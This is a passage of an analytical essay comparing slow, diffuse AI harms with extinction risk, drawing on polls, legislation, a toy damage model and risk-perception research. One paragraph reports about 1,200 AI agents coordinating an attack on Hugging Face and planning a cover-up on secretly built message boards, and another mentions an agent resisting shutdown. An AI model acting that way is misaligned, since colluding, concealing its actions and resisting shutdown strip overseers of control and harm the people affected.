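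Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy government might not rescue people from an unhealthy economy, because companies can influence the government too. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. A rescue could also make citizens more vulnerable. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it solves the problem of lost wages, but citizens then depend on the state for money while it no longer needs their taxes. They would be safe only if the government kept treating them well when it had less reason to do so.

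The point about past recoveries is weaker against this route than against Kasirzadeh's. Cruel governments and destructive movements have always needed human workers and soldiers, so they weakened or fell when they failed to meet people's basic needs. If machines took over that work, a society could treat people badly for as long as the machines kept running.

### A race between damage and repair

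A toy model with invented numbers helps separate what these stories share from what they assume. Accumulated damage starts at 0, new harms add 3 points a year, repair removes 2, and collapse becomes possible at 60.

| Assumption | Damage after 20 years | Damage after 40 years | Year in which it reaches 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm and repair stay constant | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Yearly harm also grows by 5% of accumulated damage | 33 | 121 | about 28 |
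| Yearly repair also grows by 5% of accumulated damage | 13 | 17 | never |

In the middle case, existing damage causes more damage. The total takes about 19 years to reach 30 and fewer than 10 more to reach the threshold of 60, so a society that waited until the halfway point to act would have used up two thirds of its time. In the last case, people respond more strongly as things get worse. Damage levels off at 20, where repair reaches 3 points a year and cancels the new harm.

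In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues consider only the kind of feedback in the middle case. He argues that their scenarios have people looking on as society slides towards disaster, which he thinks is unlikely because disruptive technologies have repeatedly met organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already begun. People have held hunger strikes against advanced AI development, and American screenwriters demanded limits on the use of AI when they went on strike in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the Luddites did.

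People may also act on their fears about a technology long before those fears come true. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which expectations about advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. Predictions of catastrophe could then provoke the laws or protests that prevent it. He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union's worker protections may reduce the harm from job losses, and the Chinese government tightly controls how companies deploy AI, so a single worldwide decline seems less likely than several different struggles.

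Jedlička overstates how one-sided the scenarios are. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and discusses the point at which corrective feedback can no longer contain a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and stop the process, and they propose remedies. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, but he thinks they will be badly aimed and that any country that slows down will fall behind economically and militarily. Still, these writers mostly explain why resistance would fail and spend little time on how it might succeed, so Jedlička is right that they leave out a large part of the likely future.

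Adding resistance does not guarantee a good result. In the toy model with both kinds of feedback, if harm grows by 5% of the accumulated damage, repair has to grow by more than about 6.7% of that damage to keep the total below 60 permanently. Slower growth in repair only delays the point at which the total reaches 60. The Luddites are also weak evidence that resistance works, because they lost and the power looms stayed. Jedlička expects that some conflicts over AI could become violent, and a violent conflict could itself be the shock that makes a weakened society collapse.

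More seriously, AI might reduce people's power to resist. The screenwriters could stop production because studios needed scripts. If studios no longer needed human writers, a strike would not stop production. In the model, this loss of power would lower repair. If repair fell from 2 to 0, damage would reach 60 in 20 years even without any feedback. Jedlička concedes that past success at correcting course is a biased guide, since only societies that survived can study it, and that AI more capable than humans could overwhelm the mechanisms that worked before. History is therefore much better evidence that people will resist than that their resistance will be strong enough.

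### The case for resilience

Informed people disagree enormously about how likely the worst outcome is. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Andrew Critch, who gives a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) think that gradual, systemic risks are unlikely to be existential. The disagreement comes mainly from different views of what AI will become, and no existing data could settle it.

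Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. Factories gained little from electric power until their owners had redesigned buildings and jobs around it, which took nearly 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, because organisations change slowly and the riskiest uses need the most testing, and this would leave time to fix problems. For example, share prices fell suddenly in the Flash Crash of 2010, and automated trading probably played a part by amplifying a disturbance. Regulators then made a repeat less likely by introducing new circuit breakers that pause trading.

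Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses, mass surveillance and the erosion of trust become "far more important" than catastrophic accidents or rogue machines. They compare these harms to the exploitation and upheaval of the industrial revolution, which were extremely serious even though humanity survived them. Kasirzadeh's perfect storm relies heavily on harm caused by cyberattackers and other hostile people, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor worry about companies and governments that use AI to advance their own interests.

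Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, by which they mean acting now to improve society's ability to handle unforeseen developments. Email filters and secure browsers, for instance, protect people from a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. They argue that policymakers should prefer such defences to limits on who can have powerful AI (nonproliferation), because defenders need good AI too. One advantage of this approach is that policymakers can start before the argument about superintelligence is settled.

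Resilience can mean withstanding more damage or repairing it faster. In the toy model, if damage causes further damage, doubling the threshold for a possible collapse from 60 to 120 delays it by only about 11 years, because damage is growing quickly by then. Raising yearly repair from 2 to 3 at the outset keeps damage at zero. The real numbers are unknown, but the comparison is a reason to favour institutions that fix problems early over stockpiles and backup systems that help people endure them.

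The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) disputes the essay's premise. It accepts that AI may spread slowly but denies that this makes it normal, since a slow change can still be unlike any before it. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system works against its makers' intentions, a speculative risk because its true probability might be zero. The post replies that a small chance of an immense loss can still deserve priority, and that AI could cause a catastrophe even without misalignment, by helping people make biological weapons.

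The reply about small chances is largely inconclusive without an estimate of the chance. The more important disagreement is about whether people will stay useful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI, and they think people who use AI will remain more capable than AI alone. The post cites chess as a counterexample. For years a human and a computer playing together could beat the best computer, but by about 2013 the human added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor consider chess a special case in which speed is unusually important. If chess turns out to be typical, the central premise of gradual disempowerment is sound, and human supervision will become either a formality or an expense that competitors avoid.

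The post allows that resilience may still be a good policy even if its criticism is right, so the two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. But resilience protects better against collapse than against lost influence. A country could have secure power grids, an honest civil service and excellent hospitals, all run by AI, and recover quickly from every shock while its citizens lost their say in how it was run. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose other measures, such as tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation in important industries. They warn that a country that adopted such limits on its own could fall behind others, and that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of influence.

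## Do these harms get less attention than they deserve?

Americans worry more about everyday harms from AI than about extinction, so "underrated" describes public opinion poorly. The word fits lawmakers better, though only for some harms. They have acted against deepfakes and against chatbots that endanger children, but have done much less about unfair decisions that affect thousands of people a little at a time. There is less evidence on researchers, funders and developers, but it suggests they too pay less attention to slow harms than to sudden ones.

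### What the public worries about

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about AI's present harms. Its three preregistered online experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. They were all American, except for half of those in the second experiment, who were British. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short summary, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing similar across subjects.

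The extinction headlines made readers rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed readers' ratings of present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
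| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests some will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 was significant, and it goes against the idea of distraction. The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact supports distraction and narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051, with a usual cut-off of 0.05), but it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. The 95% confidence interval for that experiment, calculated from the reported p-value, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely.

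People in the third experiment rated present harms as clearly more likely than existential ones, but gave the two similar scores for impact. The similar impact scores are odd, because extinction would be far worse than any amount of misinformation. A ten-point scale may be too narrow to express the difference.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 American voters about 18 possible harms. Both groups thought existential harms were less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than experts did. The experts may not be representative, since only 120 of the 8,000 invited took part.

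An experiment with five headlines can't show the effect of months of news coverage, but September 2026 provided a rough test. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown. In March, 55% of Americans had said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, according to *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026). *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) put the figure at 53% at the end of September. The difference is within the margin of error, so weeks of talk about extinction did not noticeably reduce people's concern about their daily lives.

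The September poll also found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People can be concerned about several things at once, so this doesn't show that extinction had become their main worry. When the pollsters asked them to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. The first answer could include a terrorist with a biological weapon, so choosing it doesn't necessarily indicate concern about mundane harms.

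An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll gives a clearer ranking, because it asked about each risk in the same way. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* lists the shares of people who saw a "high risk" of each outcome:

| Outcome | Share who saw a high risk |
| --- | --- |
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
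| People losing the ability to decide without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

The third row stands out because loss of independent judgment is a slow, scattered harm for which researchers have little evidence. Older polls show a similar pattern. In August 2025, before the recent warnings, 71% of Americans feared that AI would permanently eliminate too many jobs, and about two thirds feared that people would replace human relationships with AI companions, according to The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*.

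The public does pay attention to these harms, but polls mostly cover dangers that people have already heard of. Few patients, for example, would have known to worry about the health-care software. Public concern about jobs and hacking is therefore weak evidence that people would notice an unfair algorithm.

### Does talk of extinction distract?

The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that talk of extinction from AI draws attention away from harms AI is doing now. Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender make this claim in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real dangers, and accuse AI companies of using reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

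The September warnings revived the argument. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that people were talking about existential risk again "while deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today". Her example was military AI that already helps kill people. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, is more worried that blind belief in the warnings will make people miss economic and social upheaval.

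These critics are mainly concerned with who sets the political agenda, but Hoes and Gilardi measured only what readers think. Because a legislative committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, extinction could displace deepfakes on its agenda even if readers worry about both. The experiments are therefore evidence against the hypothesis as it applies to readers, but they don't test whether it holds for the political agenda.

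In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the political version of the argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, lets companies frame the debate around the future, and draws politicians' attention to AI that does not exist yet. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

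Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in generative AI investment. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy did so while playing down risks. Companies do respond to present harms that embarrass them, as Google did in 2024 when it took its Gemini image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. As for the second premise, the total amount of attention is not fixed. A new worry about AI might take attention from something unrelated, or make people more interested in AI's other dangers.

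They found limited evidence that companies steered discussion towards future risks, but that finding now looks out of date. In September 2026 the heads of two leading developers did so in essays, posts and speeches to the United Nations. Analysts told Associated Press that the companies hoped to shape regulation and reassure investors before selling shares to the public. That motive is plausible, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false or that they drew attention away from other concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who fears an AI takeover, has nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks the companies' talk is using up the political will that might have stopped them.

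The spring of 2023 is a better period in which to look for effects, because the first big wave of extinction warnings came then and more time has passed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics rose after the warnings. In a simple statistical model of searches, interest in existential risk was linked to somewhat less interest in copyright, somewhat more in the Algorithmic Justice League (a group that campaigns against biased AI), and no clear change in most other topics. The British government's AI summit in November 2023 fits the hypothesis better, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered topics related to existential risk. Its organisers replied that other international and national bodies were already handling bias and misinformation.

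This evidence is not conclusive, because interest in every AI topic was growing after ChatGPT, and interest in present harms might have grown faster without the warnings. But a large distraction should have shown up in the searches or the executive order, and none did, although a small one could have gone unnoticed.

### Lawmakers

In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count more than 1,200 AI bills in American states in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and almost 150 became law. They cover subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decisions and AI systems that escape control. This count gives a one-page disclosure rule the same weight as a complete regulatory system, so it is more useful to look at what particular laws do.

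Lawmakers have paid a fair amount of attention to mundane harms that have identifiable victims. In 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which targets intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes, according to *How Should AI Be Regulated?* from Homeland Security News Wire. Illinois has banned AI therapy, The Fulcrum reports. In April 2026, Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* judged that the federal AI bill most likely to pass was the GUARD Act, which would stop companies from offering AI companions to minors.

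Lawmakers have done less about biased or careless AI decisions than about deepfakes. MacCleery (2026) reports in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* that Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on such decisions, but legislators then removed its duty of care, its ban on algorithmic discrimination and its requirement for impact assessments. She says more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to weaken the law. An impact assessment might have revealed that the health-care software was predicting cost instead of need, a problem that a ban on deepfakes would not have addressed.

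Some AI laws specifically address catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and pay penalties if they break the rules. The commentary *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two more bills in September 2026, which set up a system of independent AI audits. It adds that senators were drafting a federal duty of care that would require frontier developers to design their products to minimise catastrophic risks.

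Within about six months, Colorado removed a duty of care that protected people from unfair decisions, and senators began writing one to protect them from catastrophes. This is the best legislative evidence that diffuse harms get too little attention. It is poor evidence for the distraction hypothesis, though, because Colorado weakened its law well before the September warnings, under pressure from companies that did not want to bear its cost.

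People have also cited present harms as a reason not to act on catastrophic ones. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which dealt with dangers such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and damage of $500 million or more. Members of Congress opposed the bill and pointed to present harms instead. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, calls this "bad-faith whataboutism" in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. The Nation (2024) notes that California had introduced more than 50 AI bills that year, many of them about present risks, and compares the objection to rejecting a wildfire bill because it does not deal with floods. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because it overlooked smaller models that might be just as dangerous. If lawmakers' attention is limited, focusing on either kind of harm can leave less attention for the other.

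Thresholds in newer bills could leave out diffuse harm, even if nobody intends this. According to Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a draft federal bill that Anthropic supports would apply to models that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Zeteo is unfair to treat this as permission to kill up to 50 people, because ordinary law still covers smaller harms. For example, Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot heavily. But if the bill counts each incident separately, a model that gave fatal medical advice to one person in each of a thousand towns would not reach the threshold, and each family would have to discover the cause and sue.

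In *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) propose a sensible remedy in which Congress would pass one narrow law on catastrophic risk from frontier models and another on consumer harms, including those from tools that make decisions about people. Neither law would have to wait for agreement about the other.

The European Union's AI Act already combines the two. It bans some uses, such as social scoring. It also sets rules for AI in hiring, credit and public benefits, where many diffuse harms occur, and puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says that European lawmakers have since delayed and slimmed down key provisions. On paper, Europe pays more attention to diffuse harm than the United States does, but the delayed provisions won't protect anyone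 until they take effect.

### Researchers and funders

AI experts disagree about catastrophic risk, but most do not dismiss it. Of the 111 experts surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, perhaps because they think the risks get too much publicity but still want somebody to work on them. Only about 10% of the people Field invited replied, and those with strong views may have been more willing to answer.

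Opinions don't reliably show which work gets funded. Swoboda and colleagues point out that funders continued to support organisations working on present harms after the 2023 warnings. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, which raised its yearly support from about $114,000 to about $443,000. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, though they did not say over how many years.

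These grants are evidence that funding continued. We can't tell from them what share of all AI research funding goes to mundane harms, or whether that share is too small. The total would also be hard to interpret, because some work helps with both mundane harms and extinction risk. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) trace present harms and possible extinction to the same causes: developers can't make AI behave reliably as intended, and competition rewards them for releasing it too soon. An outside audit, for example, might find a biased health-care tool or an agent that resists shutdown. Brauner and Chan helped organise the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so they had a reason to stress what the camps share, but their examples support their argument. They acknowledge that some work helps with only one problem. For instance, removing biased text from training data may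 do nothing to prevent a takeover.

Gaps in the research are better evidence of how much attention these harms get than the grants are. The trials of flattery and companionship described earlier lasted only three or four weeks, and few studies have tested whether using AI makes clinicians less skilled. Researchers publish plenty on bias and misinformation, so the shortage is mainly in studies that follow the same people for months or years. Researchers and funders therefore seem to underrate slow harms, although the expense of these studies could also explain why there are so few.

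### Developers

Developers publish detailed policies on a few extreme dangers. According to The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), twelve frontier companies had published voluntary safety frameworks by the end of 2025. Yet OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

This gap is revealing, but it is one example, and developers also work on ordinary misuse. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* reports that Anthropic published 154 pages in September 2026 on nine months of misuse of its models. To estimate properly how neglected everyday harms are, we would need to know how much staff time and computing power the companies devote to everyday risks and how much to catastrophic ones, and they do not publish these figures.

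Developers seem to respond quickly to harm that a screenshot can show, and to plan carefully for catastrophe. Neither practice covers harm that takes months of use to appear. It seems fair to say developers underrate this kind of harm, at least until they run long studies of their users as routinely as they test for dangerous capabilities.

### The case for putting catastrophe first

So far this section has only compared how much attention different harms get. Someone who fears extinction could accept all of these comparisons and still think mundane harms get too much attention. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, starts from the basic rule of risk management that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

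His example is the space shuttle Challenger. In January 1986, engineers warned that rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail in cold weather. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, but engineers put the chance at about one in 100. For a technology that might kill everybody, Price suggests a stricter standard. He uses commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk.

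Anyone who wants to set extinction aside therefore needs to be almost certain that the arguments for a takeover are wrong, not just unconvinced by them. The experts' disagreement makes such certainty hard to justify. Society can also learn from most mundane harms and prevent similar ones, even though the victims may never recover. Obermeyer and colleagues helped to repair the health-care software, and X restricted Grok after people complained. Nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. It would kill 8 billion people, and the loss is even greater if we count the people who would have been born later.

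A common objection is that this reasoning lets any sufficiently frightening story dominate policy, however unlikely. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a mugger who promises a reward for your wallet so enormous that even a tiny chance he is honest seems to justify handing it over. Price agrees that the problem is real but denies that it applies here, because many experts do not think the chance is tiny. *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (Mason, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10% within a decade.

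Some people add that uncontrolled agents are now the more neglected danger. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face and planned a cover-up on message boards they had secretly built. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that future agents could hide their actions better, so there may be no clearer warning. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction from AI. The Progressive points out that California companies have 15 days to report an AI catastrophe, and that no government body has the power to shut down the system responsible.

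The attack is serious evidence that capable agents can cooperate against their makers' wishes. It is weaker evidence about systems in ordinary use, because OpenAI had disabled safety systems for the test. The security researcher Dan Guido called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". A critic could answer that people will disable safety systems again, or that somebody will steal a model and disable its safety systems.

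Price's rule is a convincing reason to take extinction seriously, but it doesn't show that sudden dangers should come before gradual ones. The rule ranks irreversible losses above recoverable ones, and some gradual harms might be irreversible. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people could permanently lose their influence without any takeover, the rule's low bar applies to that loss too. Price thinks society should work on both short-term and long-term risks, since any sound system of regulation has to deal with both.

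### How the ranking depends on one number

Suppose deployed AI systems kill a million people over the next ten years through errors, misuse and slow harms. This figure is invented, and probably too high given how little harm researchers have been able to count so far. Suppose also that losing control of AI would kill all 8 billion people.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Expected deaths from extinction | Compared with a million |
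| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (the bottom of Hubinger's range) | 800 million | 800 times as many |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 8 times as many |
| 1 in 8,000 | 1 million | equal |
| 1 in 10 million (Price's limit) | 800 | less than a thousandth |

The two dangers are equally large if the chance of extinction is one in 8,000. If mundane harms killed ten times as many people, that figure would rise to one in 800. This would change few minds, because people's estimates of the chance of extinction differ by far more than a factor of ten. Field cites one prominent researcher who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99% and another who thinks it is effectively zero. Better data on mundane harm would be valuable for other reasons, but it is unlikely to settle this dispute.

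Only a third of Americans see a high risk of extinction from AI, while two thirds see a high risk of job losses. Those priorities look backwards to someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, but about right to someone who puts it at one in 10 million. The second person would also think that the senators drafting a law on catastrophic risk are working on the wrong problem.

The comparison between vivid and diffuse mundane harms doesn't depend on this number. Robodebt and the biased health-care software show how many people a single unfair procedure can reach. Harm on that scale deserves at least as much legislative effort as AI companions for children receive, and in the United States it gets less. American lawmakers therefore underrate diffuse harms, and researchers, funders and developers appear to underrate harms that build up slowly. The public doesn't underrate these harms, except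 perhaps those that people have had no chance to notice.

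## Why do people underestimate slow and scattered harms?

Americans already worry about many of AI's everyday harms, including slow ones such as losing the ability to make decisions without it. The narrower question is why job losses and the deaths of teenagers hold people's attention while a biased scoring tool does not. Psychologists have found several possible causes, but most of the evidence comes from research on word lists, nuclear power, charity appeals and the weather rather than AI.

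### Availability

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut that Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named the availability heuristic in *Availability*. In one of their studies, people listened to a list of 39 names. Each list had 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. When asked whether the list had more men or more women, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners wrote down the names they could remember, averaging 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others.

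In another study, 152 people judged whether K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people chose first for most of them, because it is easier to think of words by their first letter.

The shortcut usually works, because common things tend to be easier to remember. It misleads people when something other than frequency makes an example memorable, as news coverage can. Read the Sequences' *Availability* describes a 1978 study in which people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many.

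The same could happen with AI. When a teenager dies after months of talking to a chatbot, people know who died, and the family may bring a lawsuit that newspapers report. But nobody can name a patient who died because the health-care software scored them too low. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction warnings of 2023 and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. This fits the availability account but does not test it, because search counts don't measure how common people think such deaths are.

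The availability heuristic can also lead people to overlook an AI takeover, because one has never happened. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1962 study in which people who managed land on flood plains seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the largest loss worth worrying about. The heuristic therefore leads people to worry more about memorable dangers than forgettable ones, and either kind can be slow or sudden.

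### Dread and unfamiliarity

According to Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, people tend to fear dangers that could kill many of us at once, such as a plane crash, more than heart disease, which kills hundreds of thousands more people, but one at a time.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues did much of the original research on this, asking people to rate hazards on qualities such as how familiar and controllable they were. Slovic's 1987 review, *Perception of Risk*, reduced these qualities to two main factors, dread and unfamiliarity. Hazards rate high on dread when they seem uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic, and high on unfamiliarity when they are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to take effect. Ordinary people's judgments of risk rose with dread in particular. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group,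 ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies and X-rays as the 22nd. Experts, whose rankings followed yearly deaths more closely, put nuclear power 20th and X-rays 7th.

If dread works the same way for AI, we would expect people to fear a takeover more than scattered medical errors with the same expected death toll. But we would also expect unfamiliarity to make them more afraid of AI's slow harms, which are new, hard to see and delayed. Participants in the early studies described the risks of nuclear power as delayed and unknown but feared it anyway, so slowness alone is a poor explanation for neglect. People may worry less about AI once it seems as ordinary as X-rays.

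The results of the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll are also hard to explain by dread alone, since about twice as many Americans saw a high risk of mass job losses as saw a high risk of extinction. Many people presumably find extinction dreadful but unlikely.

### One victim or many

People sometimes feel more for one identified person than for a large number of strangers. In a 2007 experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid people $5 to fill in a survey and then invited them to give some of the money to the charity Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. When the researchers put the statistics next to Rokia's story, the average gift was $1.43. The usual explanation is that reading about one person arouses more sympathy than reading statistics.

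The result may not be reliable. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated parts of the experiment in 2023 with about 1,000 people and found no such effect, though they asked about hypothetical donations, not real ones.

Even if the effect is real, it does not always work against scattered harms. Suppose concern grows with the square root of the number of victims in an event. An accident that kills 100 people then causes ten times as much concern as one that kills a single person, but 100 separate accidents with one victim each would cause 100 times as much. On this assumption, people would care more about scattered deaths than about the same number in one accident, as long as they heard about each one.

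Scattered harms get less attention when the victims appear only as a statistic, like the patients whom the health-care software passed over. The charity experiments did not involve AI, so applying their results to these patients is a guess.

### When unusual things become normal

People may miss a gradual harm because they compare the present with the recent past, so a long change never looks large. Researchers call this a shifting baseline. A popular story describes a similar failure in a frog, which stays in a pan of slowly heating water until it boils to death, but a healthy frog will actually try to escape once the water becomes uncomfortable.

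In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how fast this happens with the weather. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts made in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted those that mentioned the weather. They then compared each county's temperature in each week with the average for the same week in 1981–1990.

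Moore and colleagues found that people posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but less so if it had also been unusual in recent years. In cold weeks, a temperature 3°C below the old average stopped attracting extra comment after about five years. People seemed to compare the weather with what they had experienced two to eight years earlier. Interest in unusual heat faded even faster, though this estimate was less precise.

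People might have stopped remarking on the cold because they had adapted to it, for example by buying warmer coats, or because it no longer surprised them, though it bothered them as much as ever. To find out which, the researchers measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Unusually cold weeks, and unusually hot and humid ones, made these posts more negative, and the effect showed no sign of fading even after five to ten years. At least by this measure, people had got used to the weather without suffering less from it.

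A simple formula shows why a steady change can remain unremarkable:

perceived change = change per year × age of the baseline in years

If temperatures rise by 0.05°C a year and people compare the present with four years ago, the weather always seems 0.2°C warmer than normal. After 80 years it still seems only 0.2°C warmer, even though it is 4°C warmer than at the start. Moore and colleagues made a more careful version of this calculation with climate models and found that, even with high greenhouse gas emissions, the weather would feel cooler than expected in about a quarter of the years this century.

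Nobody knows whether people get used to AI's harms at the same speed. ChatGPT is four years old, so most adults can still compare the present with life before chatbots, but today's young children won't remember that time. The formula also applies only to steady change, because a harm that speeds up will look larger each year even as the baseline moves. Moore and colleagues note that storms and floods may be harder to get used to than average temperatures, and the AI equivalent might be a large cyberattack.

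Their method would transfer well even if their numbers don't. If people complained less about wrong answers from Google's AI Overviews, they might have learned to check the answers or stopped noticing the errors. We could tell which by counting how often people acted on a wrong answer, but not by counting complaints. Organisations can also get used to danger, a process called normalisation of deviance.

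### A lake that stops freezing

If people overlook gradual change, showing it differently might help. Liu, Snell and colleagues tested this in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, using an imaginary town known for skating on its lake. Nature Human Behaviour published the final version as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025).

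The researchers recruited 799 Americans and showed each of them one graph covering 1939 to 2019. Half saw the town's average winter temperatures, and the other half saw only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the graphs in pairs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

| Average rating out of 10 | Saw temperatures | Saw whether the lake froze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of climate change on the town | 6.6 | 7.5 |
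| Change in the town's temperature | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Change in how often the lake froze | 6.4 | 7.5 |

The second row is the most surprising, because people who saw no temperatures thought the temperature had changed more than people who saw them did. The gap in the first row means a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The researchers found the effect again when they used records from five real lakes.

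One reason is that people saw a sudden change where there was none. In a second experiment, 73% of those who saw the lake data thought it contained an abrupt shift, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperature data, although the researchers had built both to change gradually. People who saw a shift also rated the effect of climate change higher. Liu and colleagues found the same illusion in a statistical model designed to detect sudden shifts. Temperatures vary from year to year, so the model could treat a small rise as ordinary variation. A lake either freezes or does not, so a run of unfrozen winters looks like a change in the odds of freezing.

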